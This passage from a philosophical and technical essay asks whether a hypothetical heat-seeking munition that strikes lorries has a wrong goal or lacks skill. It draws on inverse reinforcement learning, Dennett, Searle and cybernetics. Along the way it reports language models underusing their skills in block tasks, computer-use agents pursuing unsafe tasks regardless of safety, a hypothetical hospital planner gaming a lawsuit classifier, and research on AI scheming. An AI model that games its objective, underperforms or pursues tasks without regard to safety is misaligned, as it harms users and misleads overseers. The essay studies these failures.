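Amin and Singh are more optimistic about varied tests. They point out that some ambiguity comes only from watching the system in too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze walks to square *x* along a path that crosses square *y*. It may cross *y* only because that is a shortest route, or *y* may have its own, smaller reward. An observer can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, then *y* has a reward, and the observer learns something about its size relative to the one at *x*.

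They prove that an observer who can decide where every action leads needs few experiments to estimate how much an agent values each situation. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations, keeping the one it picks from each pair until only the best remains, then finds the worst in the same way. For every other situation, the agent repeatedly chooses between getting it for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Each choice halves the range of values that situation could have. One experiment can pose many such choices at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error. For 100 situations and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments would be enough: seven to find the best situation, seven to find the worst and seven to estimate the values between them.

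Amin and Singh call such complete control over an agent's environment unrealistic, and they also study an observer who can only add or remove walls. Their simulated mazes had 100 squares, one with a reward of 10 and five with a reward of 1. On average, an observer limited to a single maze misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried. Choosing a series of informative mazes worked better.

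For the munition, the more serious difficulty is that their proof requires an agent that acts optimally. A tester cannot assume this when trying to find out whether the munition lacked skill. Their experiments change where actions lead but not the situations themselves, so a munition that always mistook hot lorries for radar vehicles would make the same mistake in every experiment, and the procedure would infer a reward for hot lorries. That reward would predict the munition's choices in all such experiments, but it would not show whether the cause was a goal or an error.

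### Assuming only some competence

A weaker assumption might be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) address the planner-reward argument in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This does not exclude the inverted planner, which can be just as consistent as a competent one, so they also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward in some tasks. In the second case, a program can learn from those tasks how the agent plans, including its errors, and then infer its reward in other tasks.

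They tried both approaches on simulated agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network they used to imitate planning was inaccurate, and its inaccuracies worsened the results by much more than learning the bias improved them.

A tester can defend some of these assumptions for the munition. Its weights do not change between flights, so it applies the same computation each time, although that computation may work well in one kind of scene and badly in another. The tester can also reasonably assume that the munition is near-optimal in conditions like those of training, where it hit its target nearly every time. This assumption is enough to dismiss the inverted planner, but the network may stop being competent under a distribution shift. The tester cannot claim to know the munition's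 reward in any task, because even the training flights fit a reward for hitting hot objects as well as they fit one for hitting radar vehicles.

### Working out how much remains unknown

Other researchers try to describe the ambiguity exactly instead of removing it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) does this for several kinds of data and notes that combining sources can remove some of the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together rewards that a learning program could not tell apart even with unlimited data. The method assumes a rule *f* that turns a reward into behaviour. Two rewards are indistinguishable when the rule gives the same behaviour for both, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*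 (2024) writes as *f*(*R*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*R*<sub>2</sub>).

If *f* is the softmax rule and the munition's consistency is known, its 95% rate fixes the difference between the two scores at 2.94, leaving unknown only a constant added to both. If the consistency is unknown but positive, the data still show that the lorry ranks higher, which is enough for a tester who only wants the ranking. However, if *f* is a rule that confuses the two objects 95% of the time, the same data show that the radar vehicle ranks higher. Deciding between a wrong goal and a lack of skill therefore means choosing between such rules, and the mathematics specifies exactly what remains unknown only after the tester has made that choice.

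Even an agent with a known goal and excellent skill can be unpredictable in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an agent that always chooses what it expects to be best and correctly predicts the effects of its choices in its training environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. It has learned precisely how patients fare under each treatment. They ask what it will do for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

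Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that match the training data equally well. In one, treatment A gives a good outcome for 20% of these new patients and treatment B for 80%. In the other, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI uses, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose, even though 40% of the training patients naturally had the same blood pressure as the new patients. The AI has the same goal under both models, so choosing the worse treatment would be a capability failure caused by a false belief about the disease.

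Their theorem also gives conditions under which an observer can rule out a choice in advance. This is generally easier when the new condition was common in the observed data. For the munition, a record of flights on which the radar vehicle was nearly always hottest would be little help in predicting flights on which it is not. Assuming that the agent predicts its training environment correctly is easier to defend than assuming that it acts optimally everywhere, because developers can compare the system's results in training with the best possible ones, but good results are only indirect evidence of correct beliefs.

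### Measuring skill first

Another approach is to measure skill separately and then see how much of it the system uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a ratio:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the system's skills − random score).

A value of 1 means that the system makes full use of its skills, 0 means that it does no better than random choices, and a negative value means that it does worse. A system with little skill can still score 1 if it fully uses what it has.

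In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using simulated wooden blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so it needed several readings for a reliable estimate.

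To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it the separate task of estimating only one block's height. They recorded its errors, then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. The average height of the simulated towers gave the best score possible with that model's skills. They used the same method for three harder tasks, which involved arranging blocks into two towers of similar height. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

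No model made full use of its skills on all the tasks. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a tower without taking them. The tower was not the best available.

Models could also fall short on a task while using nearly all of their skill. No model was perfect at planning two towers and then building them despite random disruptions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to full goal-directedness because they built about as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had been nearly perfect when they only had to build, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly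 the same order across all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring its performance up to the level its skills allowed.

The approach also helps with a problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise for behavioural tests in general. A mouse in a maze with no cheese cannot do better than wander at random, so random movement there counts as optimal pursuit of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring an agent's capabilities first could, in theory, deal with some such cases.

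A tester could apply the ratio to the munition. Suppose that, when the lorry and the radar vehicle are equally warm, the munition hits the radar vehicle in 90% of trials. A random choice would hit it in 50%. When the lorry is hot, the munition hits the radar vehicle in only 5%. Its goal-directedness toward radar vehicles is then

(0.05 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) ≈ −1.1.

The munition can evidently tell a radar vehicle from a lorry, and when a hot lorry is in view, it hits radar vehicles much less often than it would by chance.

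This is stronger evidence of a goal failure than the original 95%, but it depends on the assumption that the skill carries over from one scene to the other. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption when they predict performance on a large task from performance on its parts. To check whether their results could instead be explained by models getting worse as a conversation grows longer, they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task without this guidance, which suggests that length was not the main explanation. For the munition, a tester could raise the lorry's temperature in small steps. If the munition switched to the lorry once it was slightly hotter than the radar vehicle, anyone who blamed engine glare would have to explain why so little heat had such a large effect.

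Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its instructions, and they say their method does not cover goals that training may have instilled. A low ratio could mean that the model was pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, or that it was not pursuing any goal very hard.

Low skill can also hide a bad tendency. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested AI agents that operate a computer for a user, and recorded how often they pursued a task without regard to its safety or feasibility, and how often they completed such a task. The small model Qwen2.5-7B showed the tendency in 84.4% of cases but completed only 21.1%, and LLaMA-3.2-11B showed it in 88.8% and completed 17.7%. An evaluator who counted only completed harm would have ranked these two among the safer agents. But to count the attempts, the evaluator had to judge what an agent was trying to do.

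Some errors remain hard to classify even when a system has clearly shown the relevant skill. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. The researchers then removed the door but left the now-useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of trials, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key.

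These moves could come from an attraction to keys or from a mistaken belief that the key would be needed. A tester can at least ask a language model what the key is for and compare the answer with its moves. The tester cannot get this second kind of evidence from a munition whose network produces only steering commands.

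## Is the goal only in the observer's description?

Every test so far has relied on something the tester supplied, such as a list of possible goals or an assumption that a skill shown in one scene is available in another. Some critics conclude that the munition has no goal until somebody chooses how to describe it. If they are right, "goal failure" is only a way of describing the lorry strike, and there may be no further fact for a tester to find.

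### Four choices

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these properties first requires a choice that the system does not dictate. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

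The most familiar case is the boundary between a system and its surroundings. An observer can count a person's stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Likewise, the boundary of a learning system can enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best possible behaviour can differ between the two. For the munition, this choice can change one kind of failure into the other. Suppose a flaw in the lens makes a cool lorry look hot. If the boundary encloses the camera, the munition misperceived the lorry, but if it encloses only the network, the network responded skilfully to a false picture.

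Whether something is the source of its own actions also depends on a modelling choice. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Researchers can make this idea precise with a causal model, a record of which quantities affect which others. But Abel and colleagues point out that the result depends on which quantities the modeller includes, so the same system can count as an agent under one plausible selection and not under another.

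Abel and colleagues consider having a goal, which they call normativity, perhaps the most important of the four. As with the broken thermostat, an observer can attribute goals to a rock, such as rolling down a hill or convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. These goals are as uninformative as the reward of zero, which fits all behaviour. To exclude them, the observer has to add a principle, such as preferring simple rewards or accepting a goal only when it helps to explain the system. They conclude that for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, whether the system is meaningfully goal-directed "depends on a reference point whose choice is arbitrary".

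The last property, adaptation, depends on which changes the observer counts. The munition swerves when a pylon appears, but its weights are fixed, and it would give the same steering command whenever it received the same images. It therefore adapts only if the observer counts a change in output even when the underlying rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples show that the observer must choose a frame, but not that the choice is "arbitrary" in the sense that every frame is equally good. The two observers who disagree about adaptation accept the same facts about the munition and differ only in how they use a word, whereas two observers who disagree about its goal may expect different things to happen on its next flight. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive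 or explanatory power as a possible basis.

### The stone that craves cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard start from the difficulty of measuring goals. They examine a measure that scores a system by how well its behaviour fits the assumption that it is optimizing a given goal. They take the standard example of a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze and alter the maze to see what the measure would imply.

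In one version, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so it does as well as anything in its position could, and it behaves exactly as it would if it wanted cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure may already exclude this case, because it gives no credit for a goal that the system cannot affect. In another version, the mouse remains but a black hole replaces the cheese. Every route ends in the black hole, so a mouse wandering at random appears to be skilled at seeking black holes. Whether the measure excludes this case depends on how the modeller represents the mouse's choices and their outcomes.

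Rajcic and Søgaard regard these as technical problems that would be easy to fix. A test can avoid both by giving the system several outcomes it could reach. The stone and the mouse could each reach only one, whereas a munition choosing between a lorry and a radar vehicle can reach at least two.

Their granularity problem is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. In general, the observer has to distinguish a goal with *n* conditions from one that adds another condition. The munition might pursue hot objects, hot objects on the ground, or hot objects on the ground that are larger than a motorcycle. A tester can separate any two of these goals with a scene in which they require different behavior, but can always think of a further condition, so no finite set of tests identifies one exact goal.

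A tester seldom needs to settle on one exact description of the munition's goal. Descriptions with and without the motorcycle condition give different predictions about motorcycles but the same prediction about lorries. The granularity objection is therefore good against a claim to know the goal in every detail, but weak against the claim that the munition prefers hot lorries to cool radar vehicles.

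Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The munition's weights might contain only a detector for bright patches in an infrared image. In the simulator, radar vehicles produce those patches, but in the field lorries do too. Even a perfect method for reading goals from weights, which Rajcic and Søgaard tried and failed to find for small networks, would then miss part of the goal. But engineers can investigate the munition's surroundings as well as its weights, so if the goal depends on both, it need not depend on the observer.

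With a second mouse, the problem becomes more like telling goals from skills. When one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is skilfully pursuing the cheese by bluffing or failing to find it because of a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measuring goals becomes unmanageable when agents reason about one another in this way, because the calculations grow too fast.

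They want researchers to keep such measures, but to state the assumptions behind them and use them only where they fit. They propose putting systems in realistic simulations and observing what they do, without first deciding what goals the systems have. This approach would reveal the lorry strikes only if somebody put hot lorries in the simulation. Guessing the munition's goal is one way somebody might think to include them.

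In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistakes. Better experiments can meet much of this criticism. If a munition hits the lorry in 95% of trials with the two objects placed at random, that result is stronger evidence than an anecdote, although it still does not reveal a motive.

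### Predicting a chess computer

Much of this debate goes back to the philosopher Dennett, whose idea also underlies the test of agents and devices. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, a person traces the electrical states of its circuits. From the design stance, the person reads the program and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the person works out the best move for winning, given the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. For the best chess computers of the time, only the intentional stance was practical.

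Dennett holds that something is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for explaining and predicting it. The decision to use that strategy is practical and, in his words, "not intrinsically right or wrong". The strategy is useful when the system is good at what it does. This may be why people are inclined to describe the lorry strike in terms of goals, but not the cloud miss. Assuming a goal and the skill to reach it helps to predict the flight into the lorry, but doesn't help to predict what happens in the cloud case.

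Dennett also says that when such a prediction fails, people usually keep assuming that the other party is rational and change their view of what it knows or wants. After the munition hits the lorry, the sceptic changes their view of what it knew, and the defender changes their view of what it wanted.

Dennett accepts that judgments about beliefs and desires depend on each other in this way. For living creatures, he narrows down which beliefs and desires to attribute by looking at their regular behaviour and what they need to survive, and by assuming that natural selection has designed them well. Training might play a similar role for a network, but it helps little here because rewards for radar vehicles and for hot objects were equal on every simulated flight.

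### When a pattern is real

Twenty years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that a description can depend on a stance and still capture something real. He printed frames of 900 black or white dots, made by adding varying amounts of random noise to the same row of black bars. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots break the pattern, the sender can state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions at about 10 bits each, which takes roughly 90 bits plus the rule. If noise makes every dot equally likely to be black or white, the rule saves nothing.

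For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. An observer's eyesight, knowledge and interests only affect which real patterns the observer notices.

The munition's flights can pass the same test. Suppose a tester records 5,000 left or right turns in scenes with a hot lorry and a cool radar vehicle, and that the best turn for reaching one is also the best for reaching the other half the time. A plain list of the turns takes 5,000 bits. If the munition takes the best turn toward the lorry 90% of the time, someone who knows the layout of each scene can predict most of the turns and needs information only about the exceptions. With efficient coding and independent errors, this takes about

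5,000 × (−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1) ≈ 2,345 bits,

plus a short statement of the rule. Assuming that the munition steers accurately toward the radar vehicle saves nothing, because that predicts only half the turns. The flights therefore contain a real pattern, and it concerns heat.

However, this does not establish that the pattern is a goal, because the sceptic's description, "pursues radar vehicles but takes heat as their sign", predicts exactly the same turns. It saves the same 2,655 bits, minus the bits needed for a few more words.

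Dennett also offers an example in which the observer knows everything about the mechanism. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule. Some arrangements of cells can carry out any computation, so a huge one could play chess. An observer could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, but one who recognized it as a chess program could instead work out a good move and expect the program to make it. Such predictions would sometimes be wrong, for example if the program played badly, but they would take far less work. Similarly, a useful description of the munition's goal would remain just as useful to an observer who had a complete account of its weights.

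### What a wall can compute

Critics of goal-talk can use a distinction that the philosopher John Searle draws in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He separates intrinsic features, which a thing has whatever anyone thinks of it, from observer-relative features, which it has only because somebody treats it in a certain way. He argues that computation is observer-relative, because physical states count as 0s and 1s only when somebody assigns those meanings to them. On the loosest definition of computation, even the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He accepts that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but thinks that observers would still have to assign the meanings.

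A critic could say the same of the munition, since nothing in its physics is labelled "target". But Searle treats thermostats differently from computers, because people define thermostats by the physical effects they produce. He also says that explorers could discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but not objects functioning as chairs unless somebody used them that way. The munition's tendency to end its flights at hot objects is like the chair shape, because a tester can discover it without deciding what the munition is for. Calling the lorry strike a failure also requires a purpose or a rule, which people have to supply.

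Searle also says that finding a pattern in a system does not explain how the system works, though it lets us make predictions and infer that something is producing the pattern. He thinks that once scientists understand how the nerve cells in a frog's eye detect insects, describing the eye as a computer becomes irrelevant.

Dennett sees more causal significance in patterns. He notes that a sign reading "Free Lunch" would affect crowds differently in New York and Tokyo, and that what people take it to mean predicts the effect better than its colour or lettering does. For him, finding a pattern that predicts the effect of an experimenter's change is finding a cause. Swapping the temperatures of the lorry and the radar vehicle is such an experiment, but the sceptic and the defender expect the same result from it.

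### Goals first or behaviour first

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the dispute to neural networks by contrasting goal realism, the view that goals are fundamental in explaining behaviour, with goal reductionism, the view that goals are only a way of sorting behaviour into patterns. A realist might picture a network with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. A reductionist expects a collection of learned habits, each triggered by certain circumstances, and people may or may not find it useful to summarize these habits as a goal.

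Belrose and Pope defend reductionism and argue that even an explicit inner objective can be a poor predictor of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations, a classifier estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Given enough plans, they expect it to choose ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They do not expect it to find ingenious ways of preventing lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers. The CoinRun agent is a real example of a similar mismatch. Its critic, the part that most resembled a stored objective, assigned high value to the wall, but the agent ran past it.

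They also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at small black dots, which in its surroundings are often flies. Snapping at dots and snapping at flies help it survive equally well, so natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal for selection to determine. In their view, evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet, and such systems are aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice".

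That answer is good while the frog stays among flies, but it is less helpful for the munition, which met a situation that its training did not cover. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that reductionism leaves open which learned patterns will dominate in such situations. A reductionist can still ask whether the munition will fly skilfully at hot lorries, and can call it a goal failure if it does, because the definitions from Langosco and colleagues and from Shah and colleagues do not require an inner goal. Reductionism therefore conflicts with one explanation of goal failures, but it does not imply that goal failures do not exist.

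Goal realism also has defenders. Belrose and Pope call speculation about hidden motivations unfalsifiable. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader replied that this would be true only if nobody could ever develop tools that could detect them. Another argued that some humans seem to have internal goals, since some change to their brains could make them coherently pursue something else. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback and that the essay's main argument did not depend on it.

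### Relative but measurable

Velocity is relative to a frame, but it is still real, and people can't assign it as they like. A munition might move at 50 metres per second relative to the ground and at 10 relative to an aircraft flying the same way. Observers on the ground and in the aircraft can convert each other's figures, and they agree about whether the munition will hit a tower. The case of the flawed lens is similar. An observer can say that the munition misperceived the lorry or that the network received a false picture, but the flight path is the same under both descriptions, and so is the remedy of replacing the lens.

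Philosophers have also challenged the inference from "observer-relative" to "unreal" in Searle's work. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) responds to his arguments that the symbols in a computer are observer-relative or otherwise less than fully and objectively real. Money, to take a simpler example, has value only because people treat it as valuable, but they can still be right or wrong about how much is in a bank account.

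In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) calls purposeful agents a mental construct of observers. She defines goal-directed behaviour as a process that leads from many starting states to a few final ones, and argues that it appears only when somebody draws a suitable boundary around the system. In her thought experiment, a demon opens a door between two chambers of gas only for molecules moving left. An observer who ignores the demon sees a gas that seems to have the goal of shrinking into the left chamber. An observer who includes the demon and its memory finds a record of where every molecule started, and the apparent goal disappears.

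Even in Samengo's account, some attributions are better than others. If the demon stops working on weekends, an observer who thinks the gas simply wants to shrink will start making bad predictions. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He notes that nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns, though people have by selling them.

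An observer can also require more than successful prediction before attributing a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. This condition would exclude thermostats, since a single mechanical description covers everything they do. It might also exclude the munition, if all its strikes came from one simple reaction to bright patches. Adopting such a condition is a choice of frame, but people can give reasons for it.

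### When the descriptions come apart

Choosing between some goal descriptions is unlike choosing a reference frame for measuring velocity. Observers in different frames agree about every collision, including future ones. The descriptions "pursues radar vehicles" and "pursues hot objects" fit every flight in the simulator equally well, but they imply different behaviour towards a hot lorry. They are therefore rival hypotheses, though they can look like two ways of saying the same thing before anyone has tested them.

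Dennett had a similar disagreement with the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which report the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison understated how much interpretations could differ. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a third, Ella. Both predict her behavior well, but they sometimes disagree, perhaps about whether she will order steak or lobster, or whether she will take her own life. Each is sometimes right and treats the wrong predictions as noise. Dennett argued that there might then be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

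He did not think every interpretation could survive this way, since some need ever more far-fetched excuses. After a hundred strikes on lorries, the claim that the munition pursues radar vehicles and perceives them accurately would be one of these. But before the first such flight, both descriptions fitted all the evidence. The reply that a goal is real if it predicts better than its rivals does not help at that stage, because neither description has yet predicted better than the other. This is a serious limit for anyone who must approve a weapon in advance. Knowing how networks learn might lead an engineer to suspect that the munition pursues heat, the simpler cue, but the engineer would still need to test this.

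The distinction between a wrong goal and a consistent mistake is less stable. A visible antenna might distinguish the two descriptions, but only if the network can recognize antennas. If it can detect only heat, no scene will distinguish them, and choosing between them begins to resemble choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The tuning test from Shah and colleagues could still classify the strike, but only by a convention about what counts as "capable".

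### Three claims that people run together

The case against goals often moves between three claims without marking the difference:

- An observer can describe any system as having a goal.
- No such description is better than the others.
- It makes no practical difference which description people choose.

Abel and colleagues' rock example shows that an observer can find a goal in anything. But a goal that fits every possible behaviour rules nothing out, so it is useless for prediction. A description that correctly predicts where the munition will strike is more useful than these empty descriptions, even though they are always available.

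Whether one description is better than another depends on which two an observer compares. The table gives three comparisons with "competently pursues hot objects".

| Rival description | Where the predictions differ | What depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the worst action, with a penalty for hitting hot objects | Nowhere | Only the wording |
| Pursues radar vehicles and perceives them accurately | Wherever something else is hotter than the radar vehicle | Whether hot lorries are at risk |
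| Pursues radar vehicles but takes heat as their sign | Only where the network can use another cue | Whether clearer cues would help |

The claim that no description of the goal is better than another is true for the inverted pair, and for fine details of a goal that nobody has tested yet. It may be true for Ella. It is false for the choice between "radar vehicles" and "hot objects" once a tester has flown the munition near hot lorries.

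The choice of description can matter a great deal even when the evidence favours neither. Until the munition is tested with a hot lorry, every simulated flight fits both the belief that it pursues radar vehicles and the belief that it pursues heat. A commander who believes that it pursues heat would keep it away from busy roads, but one who believes that it pursues radar vehicles might send it along one and endanger lorry drivers if it does pursue heat.

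## Does persistent, adaptive pursuit of a wrong outcome mark a real category?

The commander keeps the munition away from busy roads because it tends to steer toward any hot lorry that comes into view, going round obstacles and correcting its course when the wind pushes it aside. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have tried to say what distinguishes such tendencies from other physical behaviour. If they succeeded, a tester could recognize that a system is directed at something without first working out what goes on inside it.

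### Purpose as the correction of error

This work began during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

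In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a definition. They considered only how an object responds to its surroundings and changes them, not its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.

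They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but denied that purpose is only a matter of interpretation. They considered it a physiological fact that someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the result, not the individual muscle movements. They also denied that every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock runs in an orderly way but not toward any final condition, and a gun can be fired at random, so the purpose belongs to the person holding it. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

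What the torpedo has is negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls the correction. Suppose that the munition is flying 10 degrees to the left of a hot object, and that at each step it turns back by *k* times its error. Then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error.

If *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 degrees to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If *k* is 2.5, the munition overshoots to 15 degrees on the right, then 22.5 on the left, then about 34 on the right, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that fails in this way, and compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their mouths.

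The equation separates the two kinds of failure. A bad value of *k* is a lack of skill and spoils the approach to any target. A goal failure occurs when *k* is good but the munition is correcting its error relative to the wrong object. A tester can identify that object from the flight path, without finding either quantity inside the network. If the path bends when the lorry moves but not when the radar vehicle moves, the munition is correcting toward the lorry.

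The 1943 account counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that a motionless object then "behaves" whenever things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reports another of their examples, an early description of a goal failure in which a weapon is organized to kill innocent people although its designer did not intend this.

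### Persistence and plasticity

Later theorists wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would cover animals, organs and machines without relying on words such as "aim" or "want". Simon observed in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) that most people who had worked on such words had tried to replace them with terms that don't refer to purposes. Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel used plasticity and persistence, the two properties that Lee and McShea also use. In Tugby's summary, a plastic system reaches the same outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and a persistent system compensates for disturbances within some range.

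A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Braithwaite looked for patterns of compensation in what systems actually do, whereas Sommerhoff defined his version partly by what they would do in other circumstances. Nagel added conditions on how a system's parts can vary.

A standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, explains that the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change and together return the water content to that level.

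On this theory, directedness is a property of the system as it is now. The designers' intentions may explain how the system came to be directed at something, but they don't make it directed or determine its target. The munition can therefore be directed at hot objects even though nobody intended that, and defenders of the term "goal failure" need this to be possible. Theories that derive a thing's function from its history give a different answer, because on those theories training and design help determine what the munition is for.

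### Goals that a system never reaches

A definition based on successful trials is hard to apply to failures. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat that crouches by a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but its crouching would fit a hunt for a bird just as well. If a system rarely or never succeeds, we cannot use its successes to tell what its goal is, or whether it has one.

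We can't identify the cat's goal just from what it would have done if something had appeared. It would have chased a mouse, dodging the furniture and pouncing. But Scheffler pointed out that it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it was not crouching there for cream.

Tugby shows that other counterexamples closely resemble ones from a debate about dispositions, which are properties such as fragility or solubility. A wire can be live even if touching it would produce no current, because a safety device would instantly cut the power. Likewise, a cat can be waiting for a mouse even if it wouldn't pounce when one appeared, because its owner would immediately hand it some salmon.

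Douglas Ehring imagined a case even closer to the munition, a bird of prey that systematically wounds its victims without killing them. The test of persistence and plasticity implies that its goal is to wound, but it may be trying to kill and doing it badly, for instance because the prey's shadows confuse it. Anyone who saw only the wounded prey would face the same choice as an investigator at the site of the lorry strike.

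Philosophers have tried to fix the definition by adding "unless something interferes". Tugby argues that nobody could list every possible interference, and that without a list the definition means only that the system reaches its goal unless it doesn't.

This is a serious objection to a definition of goals, but less serious for a tester, who does not need a statement that covers every circumstance. The tester can claim that in clear air, with gusts of up to 10 metres per second, the munition hits the hottest object within 2 kilometres in at least 90% of trials. These conditions are fixed, and a series of flights could prove the claim false.

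Tugby himself suggests that directedness may be a real disposition, or power, which a system can have without ever showing it, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Such powers can come in degrees. He acknowledges that it is unclear whether they could be directed at something impossible. The view allows for goals that a system never reaches, but a tester still has to infer the power from what the system does.

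It does clarify the cloud miss. Thick cloud interferes with the munition without changing its weights, so the munition that veered into an empty field still had its tendency to fly at hot objects. Its goal was wrong throughout the flight but did not cause that miss. A system can therefore have the wrong goal and still suffer a capability failure, and an investigator has to establish which one caused the harm.

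### Why a pendulum is not seeking rest

The definition is also too broad. A pendulum returns to the bottom of its arc from either side and after every gust of wind. A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the lowest point. Both are plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say they have goals. Bedau calls the task of excluding such systems the equilibrium problem.

Nagel thought that such systems were too simple, and proposed that a goal-directed system must depend on variables that can change independently. Bedau tries several versions of this condition and finds a counterexample to each:

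- **At least two independent variables.** Hang the pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and temperature vary independently, but the pendulum still has no goal.
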